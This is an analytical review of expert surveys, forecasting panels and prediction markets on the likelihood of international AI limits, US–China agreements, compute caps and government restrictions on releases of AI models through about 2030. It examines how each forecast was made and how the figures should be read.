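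Comments elsewhere in the survey help explain the worry about enforcement. Respondents to the nuclear section agreed that there is no robust way to verify how AI is used in nuclear command systems. A state could change the software that advises its commanders without any visible sign, whereas inspectors can count missiles and silos. Respondents also complained that the US government cannot "independently verify the behaviors of AI systems" before using them for critical military functions. If it cannot properly test the systems it buys, it would probably find a rival's secret systems even harder to check.

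One respondent questioned the focus on Washington and Beijing, arguing that the decisive competition may be over which models become the standard infrastructure for governments, armed forces and businesses in other countries. If so, an agreement between the two powers could hold and still leave much military use of AI uncontrolled.

Readers cannot tell how common these doubts were, because the survey report gives counts for only a few themes, not including enforcement. The open-ended questions were also optional, and IST used language models to help identify themes before its researchers read the answers in full.

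### Escalation between the United States and China

Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation with China, 7% expected it to reduce that risk, and 27% were uncertain. The remaining 12% chose "other", mostly because they thought the effect would depend on how the two countries use AI, which of them is ahead and how the strategic balance changes.

This result could support either a high or a low estimate of the chance of an agreement. Fear of escalation gives both governments a reason to negotiate, much as the Cuban missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline in 1963. But rivalry also makes each side less willing to accept inspections or give up an advantage. IST did not ask its respondents whether a higher risk of escalation would make an agreement more or less likely.

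## The monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which advised IST on its questions, asks its own panel for numerical forecasts about AI roughly once a month. In mid-2026 the median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Unlike the CFR and IST results, this forecast gives the probability of an event by a specific date, with written rules for what counts. But it concerns a decision by one government, not an agreement between several.

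### Who sits on the panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a carefully chosen group of 339 experts:

| Group | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
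| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | They come from think tanks and similar bodies, including Brookings, RAND and GovAI |

The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

LEAP has no category for diplomats or arms control specialists, though some of its policy researchers may have that background. Others work at organisations devoted to AI governance.

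Most people in the public sample had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for differences between people who enjoy long forecasting surveys and people who don't.

Not all members take part in each round, which the Forecasting Research Institute calls a wave. Its *Wave 2* (2025) report, for example, draws on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

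### How the institute collects forecasts

Each question comes with background, historical figures and resolution criteria. Respondents give their forecasts and explain them in writing. One Wave 2 question asked for forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 of the percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs that would come from drugs discovered with AI.

For a quantity like this, forecasters give three numbers for each year. Someone who answers 10, 25 and 50 for 2040 sees a one in four chance that the share will be below 10%, an even chance that it will be below 25%, and a one in four chance that it will be above 50%. The institute publishes the median of each group's middle answers. It also fits a curve to each person's three numbers and combines the curves to show how much probability a group gives to extreme outcomes.

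For 2040, the median expert answered 25%, the median superforecaster 45% and the median member of the public 15%. All three groups answered the same question, with the same dates and rules, so differences in wording cannot explain the gaps. The same comparison isn't possible between CFR's experts and IST's practitioners, because the two organisations asked different questions.

The panel wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three waves, and for each question the institute's reports compare the arguments behind high and low forecasts. The rationales help show when people have read a question differently. On the drug question, most of those with high forecasts interpreted "AI-discovered" broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to doubt whether older statistical tools would count.

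Forecasts can be spread out because each person is unsure, because people disagree, or both. In Wave 2, the Forecasting Research Institute found wide disagreement between experts. The middle half of their forecasts for the share of physics, materials science and medicine papers that would involve AI in 2030 ran from 15% to 50%. The experts' specialities seem to explain little of the disagreement on the panel. The institute compared pairs of expert groups on questions about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. About 20 would be expected at a 5% threshold even if there were no real differences. These comparisons don't show whether the groups also agree about what governments will do, and policy researchers might differ from the other experts on that subject.

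Experts and superforecasters also usually give similar answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, when the two groups differ, experts tend to predict more progress, so the drug question was an exception.

Both groups have underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. An error of that size is a reason to distrust forecasts of late dates for anything that depends on AI becoming dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly governments will act once AI is dangerous.

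The institute can also repeat a question to the same people. In summer 2025, panellists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale whose top level, 10, is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute asked them again in spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these rises reflect changes of mind rather than changes in who replied. Researchers cannot tell the two apart with one-off surveys such as CFR's.

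### Predicting what other panellists will say

Some LEAP questions have no outcome that anyone can look up. In the first wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

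In November 2025, critics raised two objections, one of which was that panellists had only three scenarios to choose from. Someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario described would still have to predict votes for "slow", so the 28% included futures quite unlike that scenario.

The other objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think her 90% likely to win the election. Two invented panellists show how the same confusion arises in LEAP. Ana is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Ben thinks everyone will agree in 2030, and sees a 23% chance that they will all choose "rapid". He also answers 23% if he gives the probability-weighted average of the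 possible results, but 0% if he gives the most likely result.

A co-author of the report defended the basic method. No official statistic records whether AI progress was "rapid", so the institute uses the panel's later judgement as the outcome, which lets it reward accurate predictions. The co-author still thought that the results could be expressed as probabilities, provided they referred to the scenario that best matched reality. But by early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, which is what the question had asked. The phrase "a 23% chance of rapid progress" comes from the withdrawn version.

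A later question avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists in Wave 8 estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Their answers are true probabilities, although the outcome still depends on the panel's opinion. A question about whether AI was "under effective international control" might also need to be settled by the panel's majority opinion, whereas anyone could check whether a treaty was in force.

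The format in which people give a probability can also affect their answers. In a survey on human extinction by 2100 that the institute published in 2023, the median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. This is a much bigger concern for questions about a treaty that most people think very unlikely than for questions about events with roughly even odds.

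### The wave on security and geopolitics

LEAP also had a wave on security and geopolitics, probably its fifth, after the wave on AI research in late 2025, judging by the order in which the institute lists its waves. The institute's posts on Waves 8 and 9 mention only the wave's theme, and neither gives a forecast of a treaty, a US–China agreement or a compute cap. The theme alone doesn't show that the panel made such a forecast, since the wave could have dealt with cyberattacks, chip exports or military uses of AI instead.

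### When a government will restrict a release

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panel members forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave this a 25% chance of happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

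These probabilities are cumulative, so they don't mean that experts expect a restriction in 2030 in particular. If one person held all three median views, and "by 2028" means by the end of that year, we can work out the chance she would give a restriction in each year that began without one. It would be about 11% a year until the end of 2028, 18% in 2029 and 2030, and 16% from 2031 to 2034. The 18% comes from 1 − (0.50 ÷ 0.75)<sup>1/2</sup>, because the chance that nothing has happened falls from 75% to 50% over two years. The yearly chance is therefore fairly steady. The last 25% covers restrictions that first come after 2034 and the possibility that none ever does.

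The event is also broad, since a restriction by any one of three governments is enough. If the three acted independently and were equally likely to restrict a release, each would need only about a 21% chance of doing so by 2030 for the combined chance to be 50%. In practice they watch each other and would respond to the same dangerous model, so the individual chances would have to be somewhat higher. But a panellist could give 50% while thinking that any given government would probably not act.

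The institute's post reports the medians but not the spread of forecasts, so readers can't tell how closely panellists agreed. Its summary of their rationales does describe two opposing lines of argument.

### The arguments for early and late dates

Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had chosen to withhold from the public. They thought this showed that AI was already dangerous enough that governments would step in. They saw Article 93 of the EU's AI Act as the earliest plausible trigger. It allows the European Commission to have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and these powers were due to take effect in August 2026.

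Those who expected a late restriction drew the opposite conclusion from companies' caution, arguing that governments don't need to forbid the release of the most dangerous models if companies hold them back voluntarily. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, and seldom block a product before its release.

The two camps could agree about how dangerous Mythos was and still give very different dates, because they disagree about whether governments will leave release decisions to the companies. The argument for a late date is weakest if a company decides to release a model that officials consider too dangerous, or if one company withholds a model and a rival refuses to do the same. Both cases would be more likely with more developers at the frontier.

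### The directive of 12 June and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from an American non-profit, reports that Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The company couldn't tell which of its users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let it search for software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

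The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count for the panel's question, because the criteria required a restriction on the release itself and the models were already out. The same order might well have counted if it had been issued on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out. This small difference in timing matters when comparing the forecast with events.

The next case is harder to classify. On 26 June OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners access to its new GPT-5.6 models and delayed the wider release because the US government had asked it to. This time the government intervened before the public release, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns, but it is unclear whether it restricted the release or only requested a delay. The Center for AI Safety describes a decision to restrict access in its introduction and a request in its fuller account. Sentinel,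 a forecasting team that reports on global risks, calls it a "demand". If the criteria require a formal order, a request that OpenAI could legally have refused would not be enough. In its Wave 9 post, the institute left the case open and said it would monitor it.

These events partly support both camps. The US government acted twice within a month, much sooner than most people who predicted late dates would have expected. But it first restricted a model already in use and then obtained a delay through a company's cooperation, which is roughly how those people had said governments behave.

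Cooperation of this kind may become routine. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases, and both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a more standard process. If companies clear each new model with officials informally, the government could have a decisive say over releases without ever issuing an order. The event the panel forecast might then not happen for years, and anyone who looked only at that outcome would underestimate the government's control.

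### A national restriction is not an international limit

If the US government had formally ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a month, and this had resolved the panel's question as a yes, no other state would have taken on any obligation. A Chinese developer could have released an equally capable model the next day. OpenAI could have kept training a stronger system, because the order would have covered release and not development. The US government could also have withdrawn the order at any time, as it did with Fable 5 after 18 days.

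An order from the EU would be a partial exception, because its member states agreed to the AI Act together. But the order would apply an existing law to one product in one market. It would impose no new obligations on the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

A national restriction might make an international limit more likely. A government that has learned to test models and hold back dangerous ones has the staff and legal powers it would need to carry out a treaty. Its companies may also press for other countries to adopt the same rules so that foreign rivals don't gain an advantage. But a government that can stop a dangerous release at home may see less need to negotiate. The June directive is an awkward precedent for cooperation because it only kept a powerful American technology from foreigners, whereas an international limit would require the United States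 to accept restraint itself.

In the same wave, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Some panellists did expect smaller warning events to lead to "protective mandates" before a catastrophe on that scale. The post does not specify whether they meant national laws or international agreements.

The chance of an international limit by 2030 could be higher than the panel's 50%, because such a limit could arrive without the event that the panel forecast. A compute cap, for example, would stop developers from training a system at all, leaving no release for governments to restrict at home.

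The chance of an international limit by 2030 can be written as

P(limit) = P(restriction) × P(limit, given a restriction) + P(no restriction) × P(limit, given no restriction).

The panel's median forecast gives a 50% chance that a government restricts a release, and so a 50% chance that none does. A sceptic might put the chance of a limit at 8% with a restriction and 2% without one, which gives 5% overall. Someone more hopeful might say 40% and 10%, which gives 25%. Both accept the panel's forecast but disagree about the two conditional probabilities, which the question on releases did not cover.

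## Metaculus forecasts on compute limits and a US-China agreement

In June 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. That question is more directly about international limits than the LEAP panel's question about restricted releases. Metaculus users have given much higher chances to a US–China treaty that controls or monitors AI and to an American cap on computing power, but those questions cover longer periods, and few people answered the one about the treaty.

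### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus users state a probability directly and can revise it until the question closes. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the site is not a prediction market. On a market such as Polymarket, users buy and sell shares in an outcome.

People usually cite Metaculus's Community Prediction. To calculate it, Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e<sup>√n</sup>. For a yes-or-no question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median, the point with half of the total weight on either side. The newest 15 forecasts carry about half the weight when 144 people have forecast, but when only 26 have, the newest five or six carry about half, so a handful of newcomers can move the result a long way.

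Forecasts can still stay active for years without an update. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it. For a question that runs from 2022 to the end of 2049, that is almost three years. Users also have little reason to revisit such a question, because they may wait decades for a score.

Metaculus has a good general record. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.108, while someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But that score is an average across all the site's subjects, and only a small share of the questions can have been about treaties between great powers.

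Metaculus forecasters are also self-selected. The main subjects the site lists include AI and effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a serious danger. One of Metaculus's two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Metaculus users probably know and worry more about AI risk than most people do.

For some projects, Metaculus pays a smaller group called Pro Forecasters. To qualify, they need at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects, a year's experience, and a history of explaining their forecasts clearly. *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, an interview from the Federation of American Scientists, put their number at about two dozen, all with scores in the top 2% of users. Some specialize in AI policy, including Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a think tank on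 the subject. The forecasts on US–China agreements come from the site's users at large, while Pros took part in a 2023 workshop on AI policy.

### A US–China agreement to limit frontier AI

The short title of the question with the 9% forecast is "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" By June 2026, 144 people had answered it on Metaculus.

Judging by its title, the question requires an agreement that limits AI development, so one that only set up a dialogue or an incident channel would not count. But "reach an agreement" could include a political understanding that creates no legal obligation and never goes before the US Senate. Metaculus administrators decide outcomes by a question's detailed resolution criteria and ignore its background text, so the 9% can be cited as the chance of a binding limit only if those criteria require one. If Trump and Xi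 announced a limit but published no text, the administrators might not be able to establish what the two had agreed. They can resolve a question as "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, and then nobody receives a score.

Metaculus users thought domestic action was more likely. In October 2025, they gave a 25% chance that the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. They also gave a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028. Both forecasts predate the government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, which might have raised the probabilities.

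Metaculus users also thought a new international body more likely than a limit. By July 2026, 86 users had answered *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, and they put the chance of one that included at least three G7 countries at 35%. Britain, Canada and Japan could found such an organisation without the United States or China, and it could spend its time on research. The influences users listed included American opposition to AI safety agreements, which lowered the chance, and AI-related disasters, which raised it.

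The 9% is also older than the US–China dialogue on AI, whose start Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, reported in September.

### A treaty that controls or monitors AI

Two other Metaculus questions concern a US–China treaty. One requires the countries to sign it, and the other requires them to be parties to it, and so bound by it. Both are in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a series of 11 questions that had two followers in August 2025.

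Two Metaculus questions concern a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, users forecast whether such a treaty would "be signed by the US and China" before each of several years. In *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), users forecast whether both countries would be parties to one "in the following years".

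| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have signed | January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both have signed | August 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both are parties | October 2024 | not stated | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are parties | Mid-2025 | not stated | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are parties | August 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | not stated |

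The word "monitors" makes these events much broader than an international limit. A treaty that required each country to tell the other about its largest training runs would count, even if neither had to limit the size of those runs. A treaty with dozens of members would also count if the United States and China were among them. The Council of Europe convention doesn't qualify because China has not signed it.

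The chance of both countries being parties is understandably lower, because a country normally signs a treaty first and ratifies it later, if at all. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. Taken together, the August 2025 forecasts for 2030 imply that a signed treaty has about a 62% chance (16% ÷ 26%) of having both countries as parties by the same date. The figure for 2035 is almost the same. Both figures are rough, because the 22 people who answered one question may not be among the 26 who answered the other.

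Metaculus resolved the 2025 part of the party question as No on 1 January 2025, which suggests that the deadline for each listed year is 1 January. On that reading, the 16% covers the period up to the start of 2030, and a treaty that both countries joined in June 2030 would not count.

Between January and August 2025, the forecasts for a signed treaty fell by 9 percentage points for 2030, 19 for 2035 and 21 for 2040. Donald Trump returned to office in that period, and his administration's hostility to international rules on AI would be a good reason to lower the forecasts. But the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 26. If nobody else had updated, the seven newcomers' forecasts would have carried more than half the weight in the August figure, so they could have caused the whole fall without anyone changing their mind. Between October 2024 and mid-2025, Metaculus users' forecasts of whether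 both countries would be parties barely moved, which is some reason to doubt that opinion shifted sharply.

Forecasters gave a 26% chance of a signed treaty before 2030 and a 9% chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029. The extra year explains part of the gap, and the inclusion of treaties that only monitor AI probably explains more. The forecasts were also made ten months apart. The 9% is the better figure to cite for the chance of an actual restriction, because the event is closer to a limit and more than five times as many people forecast it.

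### An American cap on computing power

Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) concerns a national limit. Around the end of 2024, the Community Prediction was 41.9%, from 101 people. By June 2026 it was 39.9%, from 106 people. The steady figure is weaker evidence of settled opinion than it looks, since only five new people had answered in about eighteen months.

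The forecasters disagreed widely. In the earlier figures, a quarter of the forecasts, by weight, put the chance of a restriction at 22% or lower, and another quarter put it at 60% or higher.

Another Metaculus forecast casts doubt on the 40%. In 2025, 52 users of Metaculus estimated the chance of American compute restrictions before 2050 under two conditions. They gave 30% if AI matches human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if it does not. The overall chance must then be

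P(restriction) = P(parity) × 30% + P(no parity) × 15%,

where "parity" means that AI has matched human intelligence by 2040. Whatever the chance of parity, the result lies between 15% and 30%. Nobody could consistently hold these two views and also put the overall chance at 40%. The crowd can appear to do so because different people answered the two questions, or because the same people answered them at different times without checking one against the other. If the 52 had the better judgement, the 40% is at least ten points too high.

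A US restriction might also have nothing to do with the risks of frontier AI. Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, a copy of a similar Metaculus question with an earlier deadline, notes in its background text that such rules might come from concerns about cryptography. It also compares a compute limit for AI with American rules on the possession of weapons and chemicals. Like those rules, a purely American cap would not bind any other country.

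### Prediction markets and company pauses

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a market called *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which covers the period to the end of 2033. For a moratorium to count, the United States, China, the EU and Britain would all have to adopt it, or a smaller coalition would have to adopt it and commit to enforcing it against the others. It would also need real means of enforcement, such as inspections or controls on chips, and a ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count. These rules are unusually careful and describe a pause better than any of the Metaculus titles, but only nine people had traded by March 2026, far too few for the price to mean much. Another Manifold market, on a shared US–Chinese safety benchmark, displayed a 25% chance although nobody had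 traded in it.

The better-known forecasts about a "pause" concern companies. In June 2025, 85 users gave a 2.5% chance on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). The question would have resolved yes if one of the three had announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A year later, the price in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* implied a 13% chance before 2027. That market added xAI and required only that one of the companies pause "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

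The increase from 2.5% to 40% in sixteen months partly reflects the questions' wording, because stopping one experiment could satisfy the June 2026 rules but would fall far short of the Metaculus ones. Traders may well also have come to think a pause more plausible after Amodei's call in September to "pace the frontier". Unlike a pause that states have bound themselves to enforce, a company's voluntary pause leaves its rivals free to continue and can end whenever the company likes.

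### The 2023 workshop with the Future of Life Institute

In spring 2023, weeks after its open letter, the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with Metaculus on policies to reduce the risk from AI. About 20 Pro Forecasters and specialists in AI technology or policy took part. Metaculus published the results in a report by Will Aldred. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are medians across both groups. Aldred warned that the figures had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further thought or information could easily change them.

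Participants were pessimistic about government action:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on compute capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| Mandatory firmware that tracks how chips are used, by 2028 | 7% |
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs, signed by 2030 | 16% |
| US president publicly takes a stance against AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% |
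| Chinese president publicly takes such a stance by 2025 | 5% |

The US–China treaty in this list is narrower than the one in the later public questions. It would require each country to let the other see what it was training, but not to stop training.

Participants thought an accident would make American compute restrictions by 2025 much more likely, giving them a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first and 10% otherwise. They reasoned that a shock would win support for measures that politicians would otherwise consider too extreme. A disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led just one senior figure, such as a foreign minister or national security adviser, from any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants put the chance of such an event by 2030 at 80%.

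In August 2025, 34 Metaculus users gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. This is gloomier than the earlier forecast, which concerned a far smaller disaster, but the two don't contradict each other because an insufficient response could still include a treaty.

With so few people per question, the answers were not always consistent. Participants expected about four organisations to be at the forefront when AI first transforms the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did, with an upper quartile of seven. But on another question, they gave at least a 51% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront in 2030. The two questions concern different times, which may explain some of the difference. Participants raised the 51% figure to 68% under compute restrictions, because the leaders could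 no longer pull ahead by buying more chips. If they were right about the effect of restrictions, governments would have more developers to monitor under a compute cap.

### The scenario of a lasting pause

Before the forecasting began, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute wrote four scenarios for 2030. In one, humanity is extinct. In another, the human population is falling sharply and few people know it. In a third, a multinational non-governmental organisation controls the only superintelligent system, and an international agency prevents anyone from building a rival. In the fourth, "The Pause Perdures", people could build AI much more capable than GPT-4 but have chosen not to. The best systems are perhaps at the level of GPT-5 and are widely used, and laws, institutions and social norms maintain the limit.

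A group of participants worked out how that pause might come about:

1. OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025.
2. In 2026, a terrorist cell uses a model of that level to hack politicians' emails and security cameras in several countries. It collects real blackmail material and adds convincing fakes.
3. Many politicians resign, several kill themselves and one is assassinated. An Interpol task force discovers the campaign, and the news coverage creates pressure for a pause.
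4. The United States proposes a treaty banning training runs of more than about 10<sup>28</sup> operations. China resists at first, then joins because its access to AI chips depends on taking part.
5. New chips allow central tracking and remote shutdown. The United States makes these features compulsory through its control of the supply chain, with help from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

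This scenario describes how a pause could happen, but the workshop report gives it no probability. Participants gave a milder US–China treaty by 2030 a 16% chance, so they presumably thought a lasting pause of this kind was even less likely.

The treaty in the story depends on American leverage. Export controls have kept China at least five years behind, so it has not yet trained a model as good as GPT-4. Only three groups of companies and the US government can build anything at the level of GPT-5. China therefore gives up little by accepting the ban and gains the chips it needs.

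### What has happened since the workshop

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, close to the scenario's date, but no pause followed, and by June 2026 the company had reached GPT-5.6. China did not fall five years behind either. In June 2026, 49 Metaculus users forecast the American lead in AI on 1 January 2027 by three measures, and all three forecasts were close to two months. A ban on larger training runs would now require China to stop when it had nearly caught up, so the offer of chips would have to be worth much more to it than in the scenario.

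On 17 May 2023, soon after the workshop, Metaculus invited the public to forecast whether the US government would, before 2026, cap the total compute capacity that "individuals or companies are allowed to have" (*Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, 2023). By October 2024, 38 users had forecast, and the Community Prediction was 1%. Eventually 80 people took part, the prediction fell to 0.1%, and Metaculus resolved the question as No.

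Comparing the crowd's 1% with the workshop's 10% for the case without a catastrophe is unfair to the workshop, because its participants made their forecasts in the spring of 2023, while the crowd's figure dates from October 2024, when the government had only fourteen months left to act. The question's resolving No also doesn't show that the workshop's forecasts were bad, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. The United States still had no such cap in early December 2026. If "by 2027" meant before the year began, the workshop's 15% forecast for 2027 had only weeks left to run at that point.

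Mandatory reporting came much sooner than participants expected. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the federal government. If the order met the workshop's definition, the 15% forecast earned a poor Brier score of 0.72. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a forecast that it would still be in force in 2026 would have been wrong.

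By contrast, participants may have overestimated the chance of a commitment by the companies. They gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI labs would jointly commit before 2027 to constrain the development or deployment of AI capabilities. In June 2025, 58 users answering Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) gave a similar commitment 10%, with the middle half of forecasts between 5% and 17%. Some of the difference is expected, because the Metaculus deadline was a year earlier and, going by the title, a promise to restrict only deployment would not have counted. But the Metaculus users were also forecasting two years after the workshop and had seen the labs compete.

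## Surveys of AI safety and governance researchers

Survey organisers usually ask AI safety and governance researchers what they fear, or what companies and governments should do, but seldom what they expect governments to do. The February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders had no question about how likely a treaty or a pause is, and neither did two earlier surveys, by the think tank Rethink Priorities and by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). One exception is a small European survey from spring 2024, in which 86% of respondents called robust global AI governance by 2030 desirable but only about a quarter called it likely.

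### European experts on global governance by 2030

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes its survey as a Policy Delphi. A Delphi study questions a panel in several rounds, usually to bring its members closer to agreement, while a Policy Delphi tries to bring out their disagreements. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people in April 2024, and 22 answered the first round: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-profits, five EU policymakers and two people from industry.

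One statement predicted "robust instruments" for governing AI globally by 2030, in the form of multilateral treaties or international bodies. Respondents rated its desirability and its probability separately, from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (very desirable or very likely) | 57% | 5% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% |
| 3 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 5% | 32% |
| 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) | 0% | 5% |

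These percentages mean that 18 of 21 respondents wanted such governance and six of 22 thought it likely, so at least 12 wanted it without calling it likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this the "desirability-probability gap". But they go too far in concluding that experts saw international governance as among the "most improbable" policies, because the median answer on probability was neutral and respondents gave another statement in the same round lower ratings.

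The other statement, that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on developing and deploying larger and more capable models in the next few years, comes closer to an international limit. Ten of the 22 respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and no more than three thought it likely. 48% called it desirable and 24% called it undesirable. Support was much lower for these restrictions than for "robust instruments", which could include a UN body with no power to restrict anyone. Some respondents distrusted the focus on safety and worried more about a few companies gaining too much power.

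In the second round, which had 19 respondents, 58% rated international agreements such as the Council of Europe convention as important for global cooperation on AI. Cooperation through the UN scored considerably lower, because respondents doubted that the UN could keep up with the technology. The same share, 58%, wanted the EU to regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, though such a rule would bind only the EU.

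With only 22 respondents, the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. Six answered "likely", which in a random sample would be compatible with a true share of about 13% to 48%. The actual uncertainty is greater because only 11% of those invited replied, so the sample was not random. The respondents also answered before Donald Trump returned to office and before the UN set up its AI dialogue and scientific panel, so their views on 2030 may have changed in either direction.

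### The February 2026 survey of safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering for people who lead work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to publication. It covered three subjects:

- **Existential risk.** The median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with an interquartile range of 14 to 50%.
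- **Dates for artificial general intelligence.** The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which there was an even chance of AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.
- **Resources.** Respondents said which risks and fields deserved more or less effort from people working on existential risk.

None of the questions were about a pause, a treaty or a slowdown. One respondent wrote that "an AI slowdown/pause/moratorium" should have been its own category, with much more money and effort behind it. The respondent agreed that a pause would be "a heavy lift" but thought the alternatives looked fragile.

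In the closest item, respondents picked up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. China–US relations was in the top group, with advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth. Many of these leaders evidently wanted more work on China–US relations, but that could mean exchanges between scientists as easily as treaty negotiations. The question was also about where extra resources were needed, so a sub-field could score well because few people work in it. One respondent said they had answered a similar question, about categories of risk, mainly on that basis.

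The estimates of existential risk do contain a hidden forecast of international limits, because anyone who gives an overall risk has to allow for what governments might do. If we consider only whether states agree a limit, the overall risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(limit) × P(catastrophe, given a limit) + P(no limit) × P(catastrophe, given no limit).

Suppose one respondent sees no chance of a limit and puts the risk without one at 25%. Another sees a 50% chance of a limit and thinks it would reduce the risk from 45% to 5%. Both would give 25% as their overall estimate of the risk, and the organisers would have needed to ask at least two more questions to tell their views apart.

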